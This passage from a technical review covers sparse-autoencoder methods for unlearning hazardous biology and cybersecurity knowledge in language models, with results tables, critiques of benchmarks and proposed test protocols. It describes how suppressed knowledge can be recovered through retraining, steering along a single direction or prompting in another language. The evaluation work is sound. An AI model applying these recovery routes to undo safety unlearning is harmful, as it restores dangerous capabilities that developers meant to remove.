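*Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (Seo and Kim, 2026) makes the most careful comparison of chosen and random directions. It studies LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a model that writes text by filling in masked tokens over several rounds. At each of three layers, Seo and Kim picked the 64 SAE features most active on cybersecurity texts relative to general ones, and trained the model to shrink its activations along those directions. They repeated this with 64 random features from the same dictionary and with 64 completely random directions.

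| Directions suppressed | WMDP cybersecurity accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 43.0% | 64.6% |
| Completely random | 32.4% | 62.2% |
| Random SAE features | 30.2% | 61.7% |
| Chosen SAE features | 26.8% | 60.3% |

Suppressing the chosen features reduced cybersecurity accuracy the most, but it also did the most harm elsewhere. For each point lost on MMLU, cybersecurity accuracy fell by 3.8 points, compared with 4.4 for both random sets. (This comparison is slightly biased against the chosen features, because accuracy can't fall much below 25%.) The edited models had also largely stopped working. When asked to write answers to 100 cybersecurity prompts, the model with the chosen features suppressed returned nothing for 91, and the one with completely random directions suppressed returned nothing for 90. A multiple-choice test wouldn't reveal this, since it only compares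 the probabilities of four letters.

With much weaker suppression, cybersecurity accuracy fell to 41.2% for the chosen directions and 41.1% for completely random ones. The chosen features did better in a later experiment with a newly trained SAE, lowering cybersecurity accuracy to 40.2%, against 42.6% for random directions, at nearly equal MMLU accuracy. But Seo and Kim describe this experiment as exploratory, and it used a single training run. With the chosen features suppressed, the model also gave a valid written answer to only 72% of prompts, compared with 88% for the random directions.

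### Clamping only when it seems necessary

If the encoder is acting as a detector, one way to reduce side effects is to improve the detection. Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, tried two versions of this on Gemma-2-2B. "Clamp Prime" raises the activation a feature needs before it is clamped. "Refusal Clamp" uses the biology features only as a trigger for clamping a different feature, labeled as related to refusing requests, to a large negative value.

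Refusal Clamp brought WMDP accuracy closest to random guessing. It unintentionally repeats the random-direction test, because it pushes along a direction unrelated to biology. It is also puzzling that the method pushes a refusal feature down, which should make refusals less likely if the feature's label is right. In the examples the researchers examined, the model's output was gibberish.

Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, make the decision for a whole passage at once. They score each feature by its average squared activity and keep those with a high ratio between forget texts and retain texts. From these they take the features with the highest scores on the forget texts, usually 20 or fewer. For a new passage, they compute

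ρ = the share of tokens on which at least one chosen feature is active

If ρ exceeds a threshold, they clamp all the chosen features at every token; otherwise they don't change the model. They usually set the threshold at the 95th percentile of ρ on retain texts, so about 5% of those texts trigger clamping.

Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that a feature's squared activity is proportional to the effect that ablating it has on the model's output, but the proportionality factor differs from feature to feature. The theorem supports the first selection step because the factor cancels in the ratio, which compares each feature with itself. The second step ranks features against each other, so the factor remains, and a very active feature with little influence on the output could still rank highly.

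The conditional clamp clearly did better than an unconditional one, which ignored the rest of the passage. With the same features, a strong enough unconditional clamp also suppressed WMDP answers, but it lowered MMLU accuracy too, because it intervened in harmless passages that activated a chosen feature.

The method's measured precision depends on which questions count as harmless. In the biology test, these were MMLU questions on history, geography, computer science and human ageing, so a method that blocked all of biology could have scored almost perfectly. Accuracy stayed at 100% on the first three subjects and fell only on human ageing, the closest to biology, to 97.6%. Muhamed and colleagues also chose features by searching feature descriptions for "Biology", without any forget or retain texts, and this approach still did better than RMU. That is useful if blocking a whole subject is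 acceptable, but it doesn't show that the method can separate dangerous biology from ordinary biology.

In a more demanding test, they trained a model on the Harry Potter books and used a Harry Potter fan wiki as the retain set. The score for knowledge of the books fell from 33.9 to 1.8, while the score for the wiki rose slightly, from 35.3 to 37.1. The clamp can therefore separate closely related material, at least when the texts differ in style. It was less effective against word-for-word memory of the books, which fell only from 15.8 to 8.7.

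### Making the change persist

These clamps work only while an operator keeps them running. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) instead uses SAE features to guide a change in the model itself. After choosing features in several layers, it fine-tunes a small set of added weights to keep those features' activity low on forget texts, activations unchanged on retain texts, and writing fluent on harmless topics near the target. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) also uses SAE directions to guide weight updates.

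CRISP's retention test was harder than those in the earlier studies because it covered high-school and college biology. The table compares CRISP's results with those of the conditional clamps and includes RMU's score from the same experiment. All figures are percentages.

| Method and model | WMDP biology, before and after | With RMU | Retained knowledge, before and after | With RMU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
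| Clamp Prime, Gemma-2-2B | 58.6, 29.9 | 31.5 | 57.1, 55.2 | 58.3 |
| Refusal Clamp, Gemma-2-2B | 58.6, 27.2 | 31.5 | 57.1, 53.5 | 58.3 |
| Conditional clamp for whole passages, Gemma-2-2B | 100, 29.6 | 50.0 | 100, 99.3 | 99.5 |
| CRISP, Gemma-2-2B | 55.3, 29.7 | 27.8 | 55.3, 54.5 | 48.8 |
| CRISP, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.3, 30.9 | 34.5 | 76.8, 74.1 | 67.8 |

The rows can't be compared directly. Muhamed and colleagues start from 100% because, like Farrell and colleagues, they kept only questions that the model reliably got right. They also considered only settings that preserved at least 99% of MMLU accuracy, which probably explains why RMU looks so much weaker in their test. Farrell and colleagues' original method reached 59.2% in the same test. Khoriaty and colleagues note that they gave RMU general encyclopaedia text to retain but chose their own features by contrast with harmless biology, which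 may have slightly favoured their method.

Among these methods, CRISP has the strongest evidence of selectivity. In Llama-3.1-8B, it removed slightly more hazardous knowledge than RMU and kept 6.4 more points on ordinary biology. In Gemma-2-2B, RMU removed slightly more hazardous knowledge but also far more ordinary biology. However, CRISP also reduced Llama's fluency on topics near the target from 1.24 to 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 2. RMU lowered it further, to 0.56.

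### Training an SAE for the knowledge to be forgotten

All of these methods depend on the dictionary having suitable features. This is least likely when the target is very specific, as with a single TOFU author. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, blame the way SAEs learn. If an activation is a sum of uncorrelated parts, the reconstruction loss is

L = Σⱼ Eⱼ (1 − Cⱼ)

where Eⱼ is the average squared length of part j and Cⱼ is the share of it that the SAE captures. Capturing more of a part lowers the loss in proportion to its size. In one layer of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the three largest directions in the retained and general text had 329 times the energy of the three largest directions left in the forget text once those background directions were gone. On those figures, capturing an extra 0.3% of the background would lower the loss as much as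 capturing the whole of the author-specific part. What remains after that subtraction isn't purely knowledge about the authors, so 329 is only a rough guide.

Their remedy, SCALPEL, starts with many rewritings of the facts about each author, including paraphrases, short biographies and translations to another language and back. It then trains an SAE with an added loss that rewards similar feature values for texts about the same author and different values for retained text. After training, the method subtracts the contribution of the author-specific features from the activation wherever those features are active.

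To check the features, they divided each one's average activity on its author's texts by its activity on background text. For the five best features per author, this ratio averaged about 1.9 in a standard SAE, 4.0 in a simpler contrastive one and 24.5 in SCALPEL. They also proved that, for an edit of standard strength, if every chosen feature has a ratio of at least s, the average disturbance to background activations is at most 1/s times the features' summed strength on the author's texts. That limits how far those activations move, but even a small movement can matter in a sensitive direction. In practice, features with higher ratios tended to do less harm for the same amount of forgetting, although individual features varied.

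SCALPEL performed far better than a standard SAE on three small models, and was competitive with RMU and another fine-tuning method. These results are encouraging for SAE-based unlearning, but the researchers had to specify the target in advance and train an SAE for it. The results are therefore little evidence of whether someone could find a usable feature for one person in a general-purpose dictionary.

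### Whether a larger dictionary helps

Another possible remedy is a larger dictionary, which might have room for the specific features that a small one lacks. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, tested this on TOFU with four models and dictionaries of about 4,000 to 64,000 features. They turned down the features most specific to each author, and measured

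forget-retain selectivity = rise in loss on the forget set / rise in loss on the retain set

This measure equals 1 when the edit harms both sets equally. It differs from steering selectivity, which compares a feature's effects on different concepts. To explain the results, they also measured overlap, the share of features active on either set that are active on both. They calculated it for the 2,048 features with the largest contrast between the sets, and again for every feature that was ever active.

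Each cell gives the values for about 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 features.

| Model | Forget-retain selectivity | Overlap, top 2,048 features | Overlap, all active features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | 2.34, 2.17, 2.03 | 0.89, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.96, 0.97, 0.96 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.55, 2.62, 3.48 | 0.97, 0.65, 0.46 | 0.90, 0.84, 0.81 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1.08, 4.32, 5.52 | 0.90, 0.69, 0.47 | 0.90, 0.87, 0.80 |
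| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.08, 4.35, 6.06 | 0.91, 0.95, 0.74 | 0.94, 0.34, 0.33 |

Selectivity rose about fivefold in GPT-2 Large and doubled in Llama, but fell slightly in GPT-2 Small. Hatua and colleagues suggest that larger dictionaries help when they separate the features for forgotten authors from those for retained ones, and that small models have less separable structure.

The two extremes fit this well. In GPT-2 Large, overlap fell as selectivity rose, and in GPT-2 Small neither improved. Llama doesn't fit. From 4,000 to 16,000 features, its selectivity rose from 3.08 to 4.35, but overlap among the top features also rose. Overlap among all features fell sharply over that range but barely moved from 16,000 to 64,000, while selectivity rose to 6.06. So each measure of overlap fails to track one of the two increases in selectivity. GPT-2 Medium also fits poorly, because its overlap among the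 top features fell at least as much as in GPT-2 Large, but its gain in selectivity was much smaller and less certain.

The measure may account for part of the difficulty. It counts a feature as shared if it has nonzero average activity on both sets, even if it is a hundred times as active on one of them. The top 2,048 features are also half of the smallest dictionary but only about 3% of the largest, so results for different dictionary sizes aren't directly comparable.

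The rise in selectivity also calls for some caution, because selectivity is a ratio and can go up even when retained knowledge suffers more. In Llama, the largest dictionary raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by 132.7 on the forget set and 23.8 on the retain set, compared with 8.2 and 3.0 for the smallest. The largest dictionary was more selective but did about eight times as much damage to what the model was supposed to keep. Showing that larger dictionaries are better would require comparing them at the same level of damage.

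Two details of the set-up could also produce selectivity without selective suppression. The method replaces the activation with the SAE's edited reconstruction, so anything the SAE fails to rebuild counts as an effect of the edit. The SAEs were also trained only on the retained authors and may rebuild text about the forgotten ones less accurately, so loss could rise more on the forget set even with no features suppressed. Zehavi and colleagues did find that full reconstruction hurt performance on retained and general text before they removed anything. The weight on the sparsity penalty also shrank as the GPT-2 dictionaries grew but stayed fixed for Llama, so dictionary size was not the only thing that varied.

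### Why knowledge survives and why other knowledge goes

Unlearning with features can leave some of the target knowledge in place or remove too much. Splitting and absorption are likely causes of incomplete removal. When a concept is split across several features, an operator may miss some of them. With absorption, the operator may choose a general feature that is inactive on the best-known cases. The original method of Farrell and colleagues clamps a feature only where it is active, so it would do nothing in those cases.

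Absorption affects the passage-level clamp less, because once the clamp switches on, it also clamps inactive features. But absorption can keep it from switching on. Suppose a question has 100 tokens and the general feature should be active on 30 of them, but specialised features outside the chosen set have replaced it on 20 of those. Then ρ drops from 30% to 10%, which might be below the threshold.

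The selection rule can also leave knowledge in the model, even with a perfect dictionary. Dangerous virology uses many of the same concepts as harmless virology, such as infection and host cells. A feature for one of these concepts is active on both sets, so the third step of the procedure tends to discard it. The procedure therefore suppresses the features distinctive to the forget texts, which may reflect their subject and style more than the steps of reasoning that make the knowledge dangerous.

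Suppressing entangled features can cause the opposite failure, damaging knowledge that should be kept. Among the features that CRISP chose in Gemma-2-2B, one was labeled as being about flowers and another about financial crises, but the first was also active on texts about viral replication, and the second on texts about poisonings and terrorism. Ashuach and colleagues conclude that the features may mix several themes or that the labels may be incomplete. If the features are mixed, suppressing them could weaken the model's knowledge of flowers or finance. CRISP's training protects only what is in the retain texts, which for this task covered general biology, not finance. Gemma's overall MMLU accuracy hardly changed, so any such damage was either small or too narrow for a broad exam to detect.

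A better SAE would help with entanglement in the dictionary, but some entanglement is in the model itself. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) studies this in small networks that compress 16 known properties into four dimensions. If the directions for two properties have cosine ρ (not the share of tokens that ρ denoted above), removing one leaves only 1 − ρ² of the other's squared length. The tense and sentiment directions in the first worked example have a cosine of 0.6, so ablating one would remove 36% of the other's squared length.

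A slanted projection can delete one direction and leave the other intact, but it has to stretch some activations by a factor of at least

1 / √(1 − ρ²)

which is 1.25 at a cosine of 0.6 and about 7 at 0.99. If the two properties lie on the same line, no linear edit can separate them. In networks where two properties had exactly opposite directions, removing one direction more than doubled the error on the other property. An operator in that position can't fix the problem by choosing a better feature.

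### Suppressed or removed

Ren and colleagues sort unlearning methods by what they are meant to achieve. Removal eliminates the knowledge from the model, while suppression leaves it there but stops the model from expressing it. The paper places both SAE editing and RMU under suppression. Suppression can be enough for filtering harmful answers, but a legal duty to delete someone's data may call for removal.

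A model's answers can't show whether unlearning has deleted knowledge or only suppressed it. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) makes this point about the accuracy scores that most studies report. It also notes that the usual alternative, comparing the model with one retrained without the data, is impractical because every unlearning request would require retraining.

Samanta and colleagues trained small networks to keep the output for one property near zero, while holding the compressed representation fixed. The output's ability to detect the property fell from 0.85 to 0.50, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Restoring a single number, the output's offset, brought it back to 0.82, so nearly all of the information was still there. When training could also change the representation, the same repair recovered nothing, and a simple linear classifier did hardly better than chance.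 More flexible classifiers still found traces of the property, so a failed probe doesn't prove that the information is gone.

Most SAE-based methods can only suppress knowledge, because they edit activations and leave the weights unchanged. Their usefulness depends on whether the suppression holds while the operator keeps control of the model.

Muhamed and colleagues tested this for a model that customers can retrain through a provider's service but can't download. They retrained it on the WMDP biology questions. RMU's effect faded quickly, and accuracy eventually exceeded that of the original model after the same retraining. With the run-time clamp alone, accuracy rose more slowly. When the clamp was active only during retraining, accuracy stayed near chance for about six of the ten rounds, and keeping it on afterwards too extended this to seven. RMU combined with the run-time clamp stayed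 near chance throughout. Because the retraining used the test questions themselves, the results partly reflect how quickly a model can learn new answers, and only partly whether old knowledge had survived. Still, they suggest that a clamp under the provider's control is harder to undo by retraining than a change to the weights alone.

Khoriaty and colleagues also tried to bypass their clamp with adversarial prompts and failed, but they also failed against RMU, which others have broken. They attribute this to using too little computing power.

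Most of the evidence that knowledge returns after unlearning comes from fine-tuning methods that don't use SAEs. Ren and colleagues review studies of gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training on the forget set. These models could still produce the forgotten answers under unfamiliar prompts, and could relearn those answers from training data that didn't include them. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) extended TOFU to five languages and mainly trained models to reply that they didn't know. Forgetting in one language often didn't carry over to others. When a Qwen model had learned the facts in Turkish, unlearning them in English lowered its score on Turkish questions by 55 points out of 99, and unlearning them in German lowered it by 29.

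Xiang and colleagues also found that unlearning mostly changed the later layers and left the representation shared across languages largely intact. Steering along a single direction, without retraining, recovered about 50% of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. If one direction can undo most of the change, unlearning mainly added something that blocked the answers.

There are reasons to expect similar weaknesses in CRISP, the SAE-based method with the strongest case for a lasting effect, although none of these results directly concerns it. CRISP trains a small set of added weights while the original ones stay frozen, and Ren and colleagues argue that such an addition can't erase what the original weights contain. Its training also rewards low activity in the chosen features, which a model could achieve by representing the same knowledge in directions that those features don't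 capture. Ashuach and colleagues say that traces of the knowledge may remain, and they leave resistance to deliberate extraction for future work.

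## Tests that would show an intervention is dependable

Someone who relies on an edit to a model assumes up to five things: the extractor recovered the concept, the feature's description is right, the edit has its intended effect, it has no other important effects, and the result will last. Evidence for one of these often only weakly supports the others. For instance, many steering edits had large effects on their targets but also changed other concepts.

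Lamsiyah and colleagues sort the evidence for claims like these into three levels:

| Claim | Weak | Moderate | Stronger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The description is right | The label fits selected examples that activate the feature | It predicts the feature's activity on new positive and negative examples | It survives near misses and counterexamples, and doesn't fit similar features |
| The feature predicts something | Correlation on training data | Good predictions on new data, compared with a relevant baseline | Tests in other settings, a baseline with the same labels, and checks for confounding and leaked data |
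| The feature has a role in the model's computation | Behaviour changes without adequate controls | A targeted edit has the predicted effect | Counterfactual inputs, controls for reconstruction error, and tests of other routes |
| The edit controls a task | A few selected successes | Better results than a baseline, with a check on other abilities | Matched baselines, plus tests of robustness, side effects and persistence |

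These levels apply to a claim in a particular setting, so a paper can have strong evidence for a description but weak evidence for control. The table has no row for recovery, which researchers can check directly only when they know the true concepts. The last row combines three of the operator's claims, which are easier to judge separately.

### Whether the extractor recovered the concept

For real models, researchers usually fall back on benchmark scores. The standard suite comes from Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*. It has eight metrics, which they used to compare more than 200 SAEs. Besides reconstruction, three of the metrics matter most here:

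- **Automated interpretability.** A judge model uses a feature's automatic description to predict which passages activate it.
- **Sparse probing.** Researchers pick the feature whose average value differs most between texts with and without a concept, and measure how accurately a classifier can detect the concept from that feature alone.
- **Causal editing.** This uses RAVEL, a dataset of facts about cities, people and other entities that Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced to test whether an edit can change one fact and leave the rest alone.

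In a RAVEL test, researchers might copy the features for "country" from a sentence about Tokyo into the model's run on a sentence about Paris. The model should then place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French. The scores are

cause = share of prompts where the target attribute takes the new value

isolation = share of prompts where another attribute keeps its value, averaged over the other attributes

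disentanglement = (cause + isolation) / 2

An edit that does nothing scores 0 for cause and 1 for isolation, so its disentanglement score is 0.5.

If high scores showed that an SAE had recovered real concepts, an SAE with random parts should score much worse. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with three restricted versions. One froze the decoder at random directions, one froze the encoder, and one kept each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. The restricted SAEs scored about as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72).

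However, no single restricted version achieved all of these scores. The full results for BatchTopK SAEs in the middle of Gemma-2-2B look less uniform:

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

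With its decoder frozen, the SAE detected concepts fairly well but edited them only slightly better than doing nothing. In the version that matched the trained SAE on editing, the decoder directions could move partway from their random starting points toward concepts. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random starting direction w is almost perpendicular to any given concept direction a. The combination 0.8w + 0.6a therefore has a cosine of about 0.8 with w, which satisfies the constraint, and about 0.6 with a. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a close match with a given concept is extremely unlikely under this constraint. A partial match is easy, though, and may be enough for editing.

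They repeated the comparison with a second type of SAE and at two other sites, a later layer of Gemma and a layer of Llama-3-8B. With three training runs per version, fully trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. At the two other sites, every version scored between 0.48 and 0.53 on causal editing. The random versions scored about as well as the fully trained ones there mainly because none of the SAEs could edit the facts.

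I think the experiment shows that a good score isn't enough to establish recovery, but it doesn't show that training achieves nothing. Korznikov and colleagues similarly describe their work as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE train all three restricted versions on the same data, use several seeds, and compare the scores one metric at a time.

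Small differences in scores may also be noise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the same metrics five times on an unchanged SAE. For sparse probing with one feature, two single runs had to differ by about 0.035 before the difference was reliable, so scores of 0.69 and 0.72 could not be reliably told apart. For RAVEL's disentanglement score, the threshold was 0.004. Training adds more variation. When Chanin trained four similar SAE designs from three seeds each, a different design ranked first for each seed under nine of the metric settings.

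When the concept has labels, a supervised probe provides another reference point. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, prove that, under certain conditions, a model trained to predict the next token represents concepts so that

activation ≈ A · (log-probabilities of the concept settings, given the text) + b

where A is a matrix and b is a constant vector. A linear probe should then be able to read a concept from the activation, so they treat its accuracy as an upper bound for SAE features. If a probe detects formality 95% of the time and the best feature manages 70%, the information is present but no single feature has captured it. The theorem concerns the representation that directly determines the next token, so in middle layers the comparison is only a rule of thumb.

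### If a benchmark score only has to show usefulness

An operator might reasonably not care whether an SAE found the true concepts. If copying a few features makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it associates with the city, the edit worked, even if the SAE's decoder was nearly random. Many engineering tools work without a complete explanation, and a RAVEL score is direct evidence about the edits it measures.

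A good RAVEL score is evidence only about the particular prompts, facts and edit sizes tested, so it would be risky to conclude from it that clamping the same features to a large negative value would remove the model's knowledge of those facts.

An intervention's usefulness also depends on how it compares with the alternatives. In SAEBench's version of RAVEL, a supervised method that learned both the directions and which of them to edit scored 0.87, compared with 0.72 for the fully trained SAE in the frozen-component experiment. In *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), a benchmark of four tasks and five models, supervised directions were also best at locating variables that the model uses, and SAE features did no better than individual neurons. In sparse probing, however, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAE features clearly beat single entries of the raw activation, which scored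 about 0.65. SAE features may therefore have more of an advantage for finding concepts than for changing them.

### Whether the description is right

A description should predict when a feature will be inactive as well as when it will be active. Automated tests often make inactivity too easy to predict. SAEBench gives its judge 14 passages per feature, four that activate the feature and ten random ones, which rarely contain the concept. A judge that always answered "inactive" would be right about 71% of the time.

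Testing a feature on random passages can't distinguish a concept from its neighbours. A feature for biology in general could pass as a feature for virology because few random web pages concern either. Adding hard negatives, which are passages that come close to the concept's description without fitting it, fixes this. For virology, they could include passages about bacteria, computer viruses and hospital staffing during an epidemic. The test also needs positive examples that avoid obvious words such as "virus".

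Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a similar problem with features labelled as "reasoning". Some of these features may respond to phrases that often accompany reasoning. To test this, researchers insert the phrases into unrelated text and rewrite real reasoning without them. The survey also covers cases where one description fits several unrelated features, so the description is a poor guide to choosing among them.

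Even a description that passes these tests covers only what activates the feature. Features often promote something different from what activates them, so an operator also needs to test how the intervention changes the output.

### Whether the edit has its intended effect

Any edit based on an SAE should keep the reconstruction error, using h′ = h + D(z′ − z). In the earlier worked example, the SAE reconstructed the activation (2, 0.5) as (2, 0). Ablating tense while keeping the error gives (0, 0.5) and lowers the projection on positive sentiment from 1.6 to 0.4. Inserting the edited reconstruction instead gives (0, 0) and lowers the projection to 0. The edit then seems to lower sentiment by 1.6, but a quarter of that drop comes from discarding the error.

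A null edit, in which z′ = z, can expose this problem. If the reconstruction error is added back, the null edit returns the original activation, so the output shouldn't change. If the error is left out, the null edit changes (2, 0.5) to (2, 0), and any damage to the output comes from reconstruction alone.

SAEBench restores the SAE's reconstruction error in some of its tests but leaves it out for RAVEL, because including it often lowered the disentanglement score by about 0.02. This makes the RAVEL scores harder to interpret, because the discarded error may contain information about Paris that the SAE missed. Removing that information could make it easier to get the model to say that Paris is in Japan.

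**Random directions of matched size** test whether the chosen direction matters. For each edited token, the control should move the activation exactly as far as the real edit does. The operator should try many directions, because a single one could have an unusual effect by chance. Some of these directions should come from differences between real but unrelated sentences, like the bookshelf vector in the GLM-5 experiment.

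Replacing a feature's value with one that occurs naturally helps show whether the model normally uses that feature. Huang and colleagues point out that most possible edits create values that no input would produce, so RAVEL copies values from real prompts. Clamping a feature at five times its usual maximum may still be useful, but it should be tested separately at that strength.

**Unseen contexts** show whether the effect carries over. RAVEL has one test with new entities and another with new prompt wordings. The need for both is clear from a study of sentiment classification that Lamsiyah and colleagues reanalyse. Its researchers amplified a set of SAE features in Gemma-2-2B under four prompt templates and measured the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms:

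| Template | Without the edit | With the edit | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 45.29 | 82.48 | 37.19 |
| 2 | 68.53 | 83.52 | 14.99 |
| 3 | 80.33 | 86.61 | 6.28 |
| 4 | 86.43 | 89.39 | 2.96 |

The unedited model did better with the fourth template than the edited model did with either of the first two, so a better prompt could have provided most of the benefit. Testing only the first template would have shown an impressive gain without revealing this.

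**Simple baselines** need the same information as the method under test. If an operator uses 500 labelled examples to choose SAE features, they should compute the difference-of-means vector from the same 500 and spend as much effort tuning it. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a method that repairs wrong answers by adjusting SAE features towards the known correct answer. Their method shows that the features can correct the output, but comparing it with a method that has to find the answer itself would be unfair.

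MIB tests intended effects in a standard way. One track evaluates methods for finding the model components that matter for a task. It scores them by how faithfully circuits of different sizes reproduce the model's behaviour. In the other, more relevant track, researchers submit an extractor and a location in the model. The evaluators intervene on the concept and check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025).

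Submissions to that shared task improved substantially when their extractors were nonlinear. This could mean some concepts aren't straight directions, but a more flexible extractor can also more easily produce the right answer through a route the model doesn't normally use. MIB's strength is that it requires a specific prediction about behaviour, but its score doesn't measure the edit's other effects on ordinary text, such as changes in tone or accuracy.

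### Whether the edit does anything else

RAVEL's isolation score is the most direct benchmark of side effects, but it covers only the attributes in its dataset. For cities, these are country, language, latitude, longitude, time zone and continent, some of which depend on each other. An intervention that makes a model place Paris in Japan but keep it in Europe would score better on isolation, although a consistent model should change the continent too. Huang and colleagues recognise that a perfect score may be impossible for some pairs of attributes.

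SAEBench has two further tests of separation, both based on classifiers. In spurious correlation removal, researchers ablate a few features for a concept such as gender and check whether a classifier trained on biased data gets better at recognising profession. In targeted probe perturbation, they ablate the features for one class and check whether only the classifier for that class gets worse. Neither test runs the rest of the language model, so a good score doesn't show that the model's text would change in the same way.

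Spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation also failed basic checks in Chanin's audit. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial data with known concepts and built an ideal one from the true concept directions. With ten features ablated, spurious correlation removal ranked the ideal SAE below 11 of the trained ones. Targeted probe perturbation scores had essentially no correlation (−0.03) with how well the SAEs had recovered the true directions. On Gemma-2-2B, with 500 features ablated, scores on both tests fell as SAE training progressed. Chanin recommends dropping both tests.

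SAEBench's unlearning test uses only the biology part of WMDP, because Gemma-2-2B scored too poorly on most other unlearning tests for its scores to fall much further. The test builds on Farrell and colleagues' clamping procedure and includes no attempt to recover the knowledge afterwards, so the score provides no evidence that the suppression would last.

### Repeating the extraction

The theory of identifiability suggests a test that none of these benchmarks includes. If the data and assumptions determine the concepts, separately trained extractors should turn the same instruction into the same edit. An operator could test this as follows:

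1. Train the extractor from, say, five random seeds and change nothing else.
2. State the edit as a concept, such as "make the text more formal", and use one fixed rule to choose the features in every run.
3. Adjust each edit on a separate set of prompts so that all five have the same average effect on formality. This is necessary because the scale of a feature may be arbitrary.
4. Apply the edits to the same new prompts, and record the changes in the model's logits and in every other concept of interest.

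For runs s and t, a simple measure of agreement is

agreement(s, t) = average over prompts of cos(Δₛ, Δₜ)

where Δₛ is the change in logits from the edit in run s. The operator should first subtract the average of each change, since adding the same amount to every logit has no effect on the output.

In the earlier example, raising concept 1 by 2 moved the activation by (2, 0) with extractor A and by (1.41, 1.41) with extractor B. If the output depended directly on the activation, the agreement between the two would be only 0.71, so the test would reveal a difference that would not appear in any reconstruction score.

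A run with no suitable feature should count as a failure, because leaving it out would make the method look more reliable than it is. The test also needs to include unrelated features that are active about as often as the ones being tested, to show how much agreement to expect by chance. Difference-of-means vectors from different samples of labelled text would show whether a simpler method is more consistent.

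High agreement across runs wouldn't prove that the edit affects only the intended concept, because every run could mix formality with politeness in the same way. An operator would still need to measure side effects.

Nobody seems to have published the full test for SAEs. In a survey of work up to 12 October 2026, Lamsiyah and colleagues propose a close version as future research, in which features are matched across seeds and then edited to check whether they have the same effect. Existing studies compare dictionaries or average benchmark scores across seeds, but two runs with the same average score can fail on different prompts. For steering vectors, Braun came closer by comparing how vectors from different prompt designs affected individual questions.

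### A protocol for a steering edit

Suppose a company wants to steer its assistant to write more formally. It should list the other properties that need to stay about the same, including close relatives of formality, such as politeness and warmth, and especially important properties, such as accuracy. It might then measure formality and each listed property on 500 test prompts, with topics and wordings that it didn't use to choose the feature or the steering strength. Before seeing the results, it decides that the intervention passes only if formal replies become at least 30 percentage points more common and no other listed property changes by more than 5 points.

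The numbers below are invented for illustration. They are percentage-point changes from the unedited model, and the averages use absolute values.

| Edit | Formal replies | Average change in nine other properties | Admits uncertainty when it should | Average change in all ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Null edit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random directions | +2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| SAE feature | +38 | 1 | −22 | 3.1 |
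| Difference of means | +36 | 2 | −3 | 2.1 |
| Written instruction | +41 | 2 | −2 | 2 |

The SAE feature passes the target test, and random directions of the same size have little effect, so its direction clearly matters. Its side effects average 3.1 points, but that average combines nine tiny changes with one large one. The edited assistant is much less likely to admit uncertainty, perhaps because confident prose and formal prose often occur together in the training text. This change exceeds the company's limit for a single property, although the edit would have passed a 5-point limit on the average. Adding more unrelated properties to the list would lower the average further without making the assistant any safer to use.

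With 500 prompts, a rate of about 70% could easily vary by 3 points between two independent sets of answers, so differences of 1 or 2 points mean little here. The company should also check the results for each topic separately, since an average drop of 22 points could come from a very large drop on medical questions and no change on most topics.

Repeating the extraction with four more seeds might give similar gains in formality but changes of −3, −18, −2 and −20 points in admitted uncertainty. The intended effect would then be stable, but the side effect would depend on the training run. The company could choose one of the better runs, but would need to test it again on new prompts, because the best of five results is partly due to luck. In this example, the written instruction would be the sensible choice because it achieves more with less trouble.

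### A protocol for an unlearning edit

Unlearning needs most of the same controls, plus tests of whether the knowledge can come back. Suppose a developer wants to remove hazardous virology knowledge from a model before releasing its weights. A run-time clamp wouldn't be part of the released weights, so the developer uses SAE features to guide a change to the weights.

The developer splits the hazardous facts into two halves, so that neither can be inferred from the other. After editing the model, the developer retrains it on the first half and tests it on the second. This avoids the ambiguity in Muhamed and colleagues' experiment, which retrained the model on the test questions.

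Even with separate halves, retraining might teach the model something general about virology or the question format. The developer therefore gives the same retraining to a reference model that never saw the hazardous material. These percentages of correct answers are again invented, and guessing would score 25%:

| Test | Original model | Edited model | Reference model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
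| Second half, in English | 60 | 27 | 26 |
| Second half, in French | 56 | 43 | 26 |
| Second half, in English, after retraining on the first | 62 | 51 | 31 |
| Vaccines and ordinary virology | 70 | 67 | 69 |

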